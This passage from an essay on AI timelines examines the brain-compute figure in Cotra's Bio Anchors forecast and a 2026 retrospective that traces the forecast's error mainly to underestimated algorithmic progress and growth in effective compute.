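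Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. A bound of this kind holds only if the brute-force method would work, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a model like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not much above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design had a good chance of working, especially with decades of further innovation.

If the anchors are bounds, it matters whether the brain figure is too high or too low. Suppose 10^15 FLOP/s is enough but a forecaster uses 10^17. The bound is still valid, though at Cotra's growth rates it is nine or ten years later than necessary. If the forecaster uses 10^15 but the brute-force method needs 10^17, the bound is too early and may fail. An estimate of sufficient compute therefore suits this purpose, since it can be well above the minimum without making the bound false.

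However, Cotra also used her model to give a central estimate, a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She argued that the chance of finding methods that need less computation roughly balanced the chance of delays from problems other than computation. For a median, overestimating the brain figure is as much of an error as underestimating it.

### The 2026 retrospective

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, reviews Cotra's forecast. By then a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The essay attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the real rate was about 200 per cent. She also left out the growing length of training runs. Her estimates of spending and of the price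 of computation were fairly close.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. In that study, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold with the task's difficulty and is faster on hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had openly said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

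According to the essay, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 looks too high for Cotra, because her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply 2.4 to 2.6, and the essay also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of computation before any gains from algorithms. If it is too high, she underestimated growth by even more than the essay claims. Either way, the growth estimates were the main problem. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

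The brain figure is not among the inputs that the essay identifies as wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, even the choice of anchors mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result.

This doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s is right, because an error of one order of magnitude would have been hard to notice next to an error in the growth rates that moved the forecast by more than a decade. But the brain figure couldn't plausibly have caused an error that large. Moving Cotra's median from 2052 to 2030 without changing her growth rates would have required lowering the brain figure by about five orders of magnitude, to around 10^10 FLOP/s, which is about what EfficientNet-B2 needs just to classify images as fast as a person does.

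The retrospective also finds Yudkowsky only partly right. AI has kept improving mostly through larger training runs, without the new paradigm he expected, and systems have gone far beyond GPT-3. But Astral Codex Ten credits him with a broader argument for dates before 2050, that AI would arrive early if either deep learning succeeded quickly or researchers found something better.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the retrospective, questioned another input, the adjustment from brains to machines. *Open Thread 422* quotes his objection that Cotra relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, so they would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet Cotra had introduced the adjustment because algorithms improve. In the neural network anchors, she multiplied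 the brain figure by this adjustment, so a tenfold error in either has the same 63-fold effect on training compute.

Recent training runs weakly test the lowest brain figures. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about 5×10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that equals about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. With a brain figure of 10^13, the short-horizon anchor requires only 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Cotra expected transformative AI to raise world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30, and nothing like that has happened. The economy may be slow to respond. Otherwise, the brain figure or the horizon is probably too low, but the training run can't show which.
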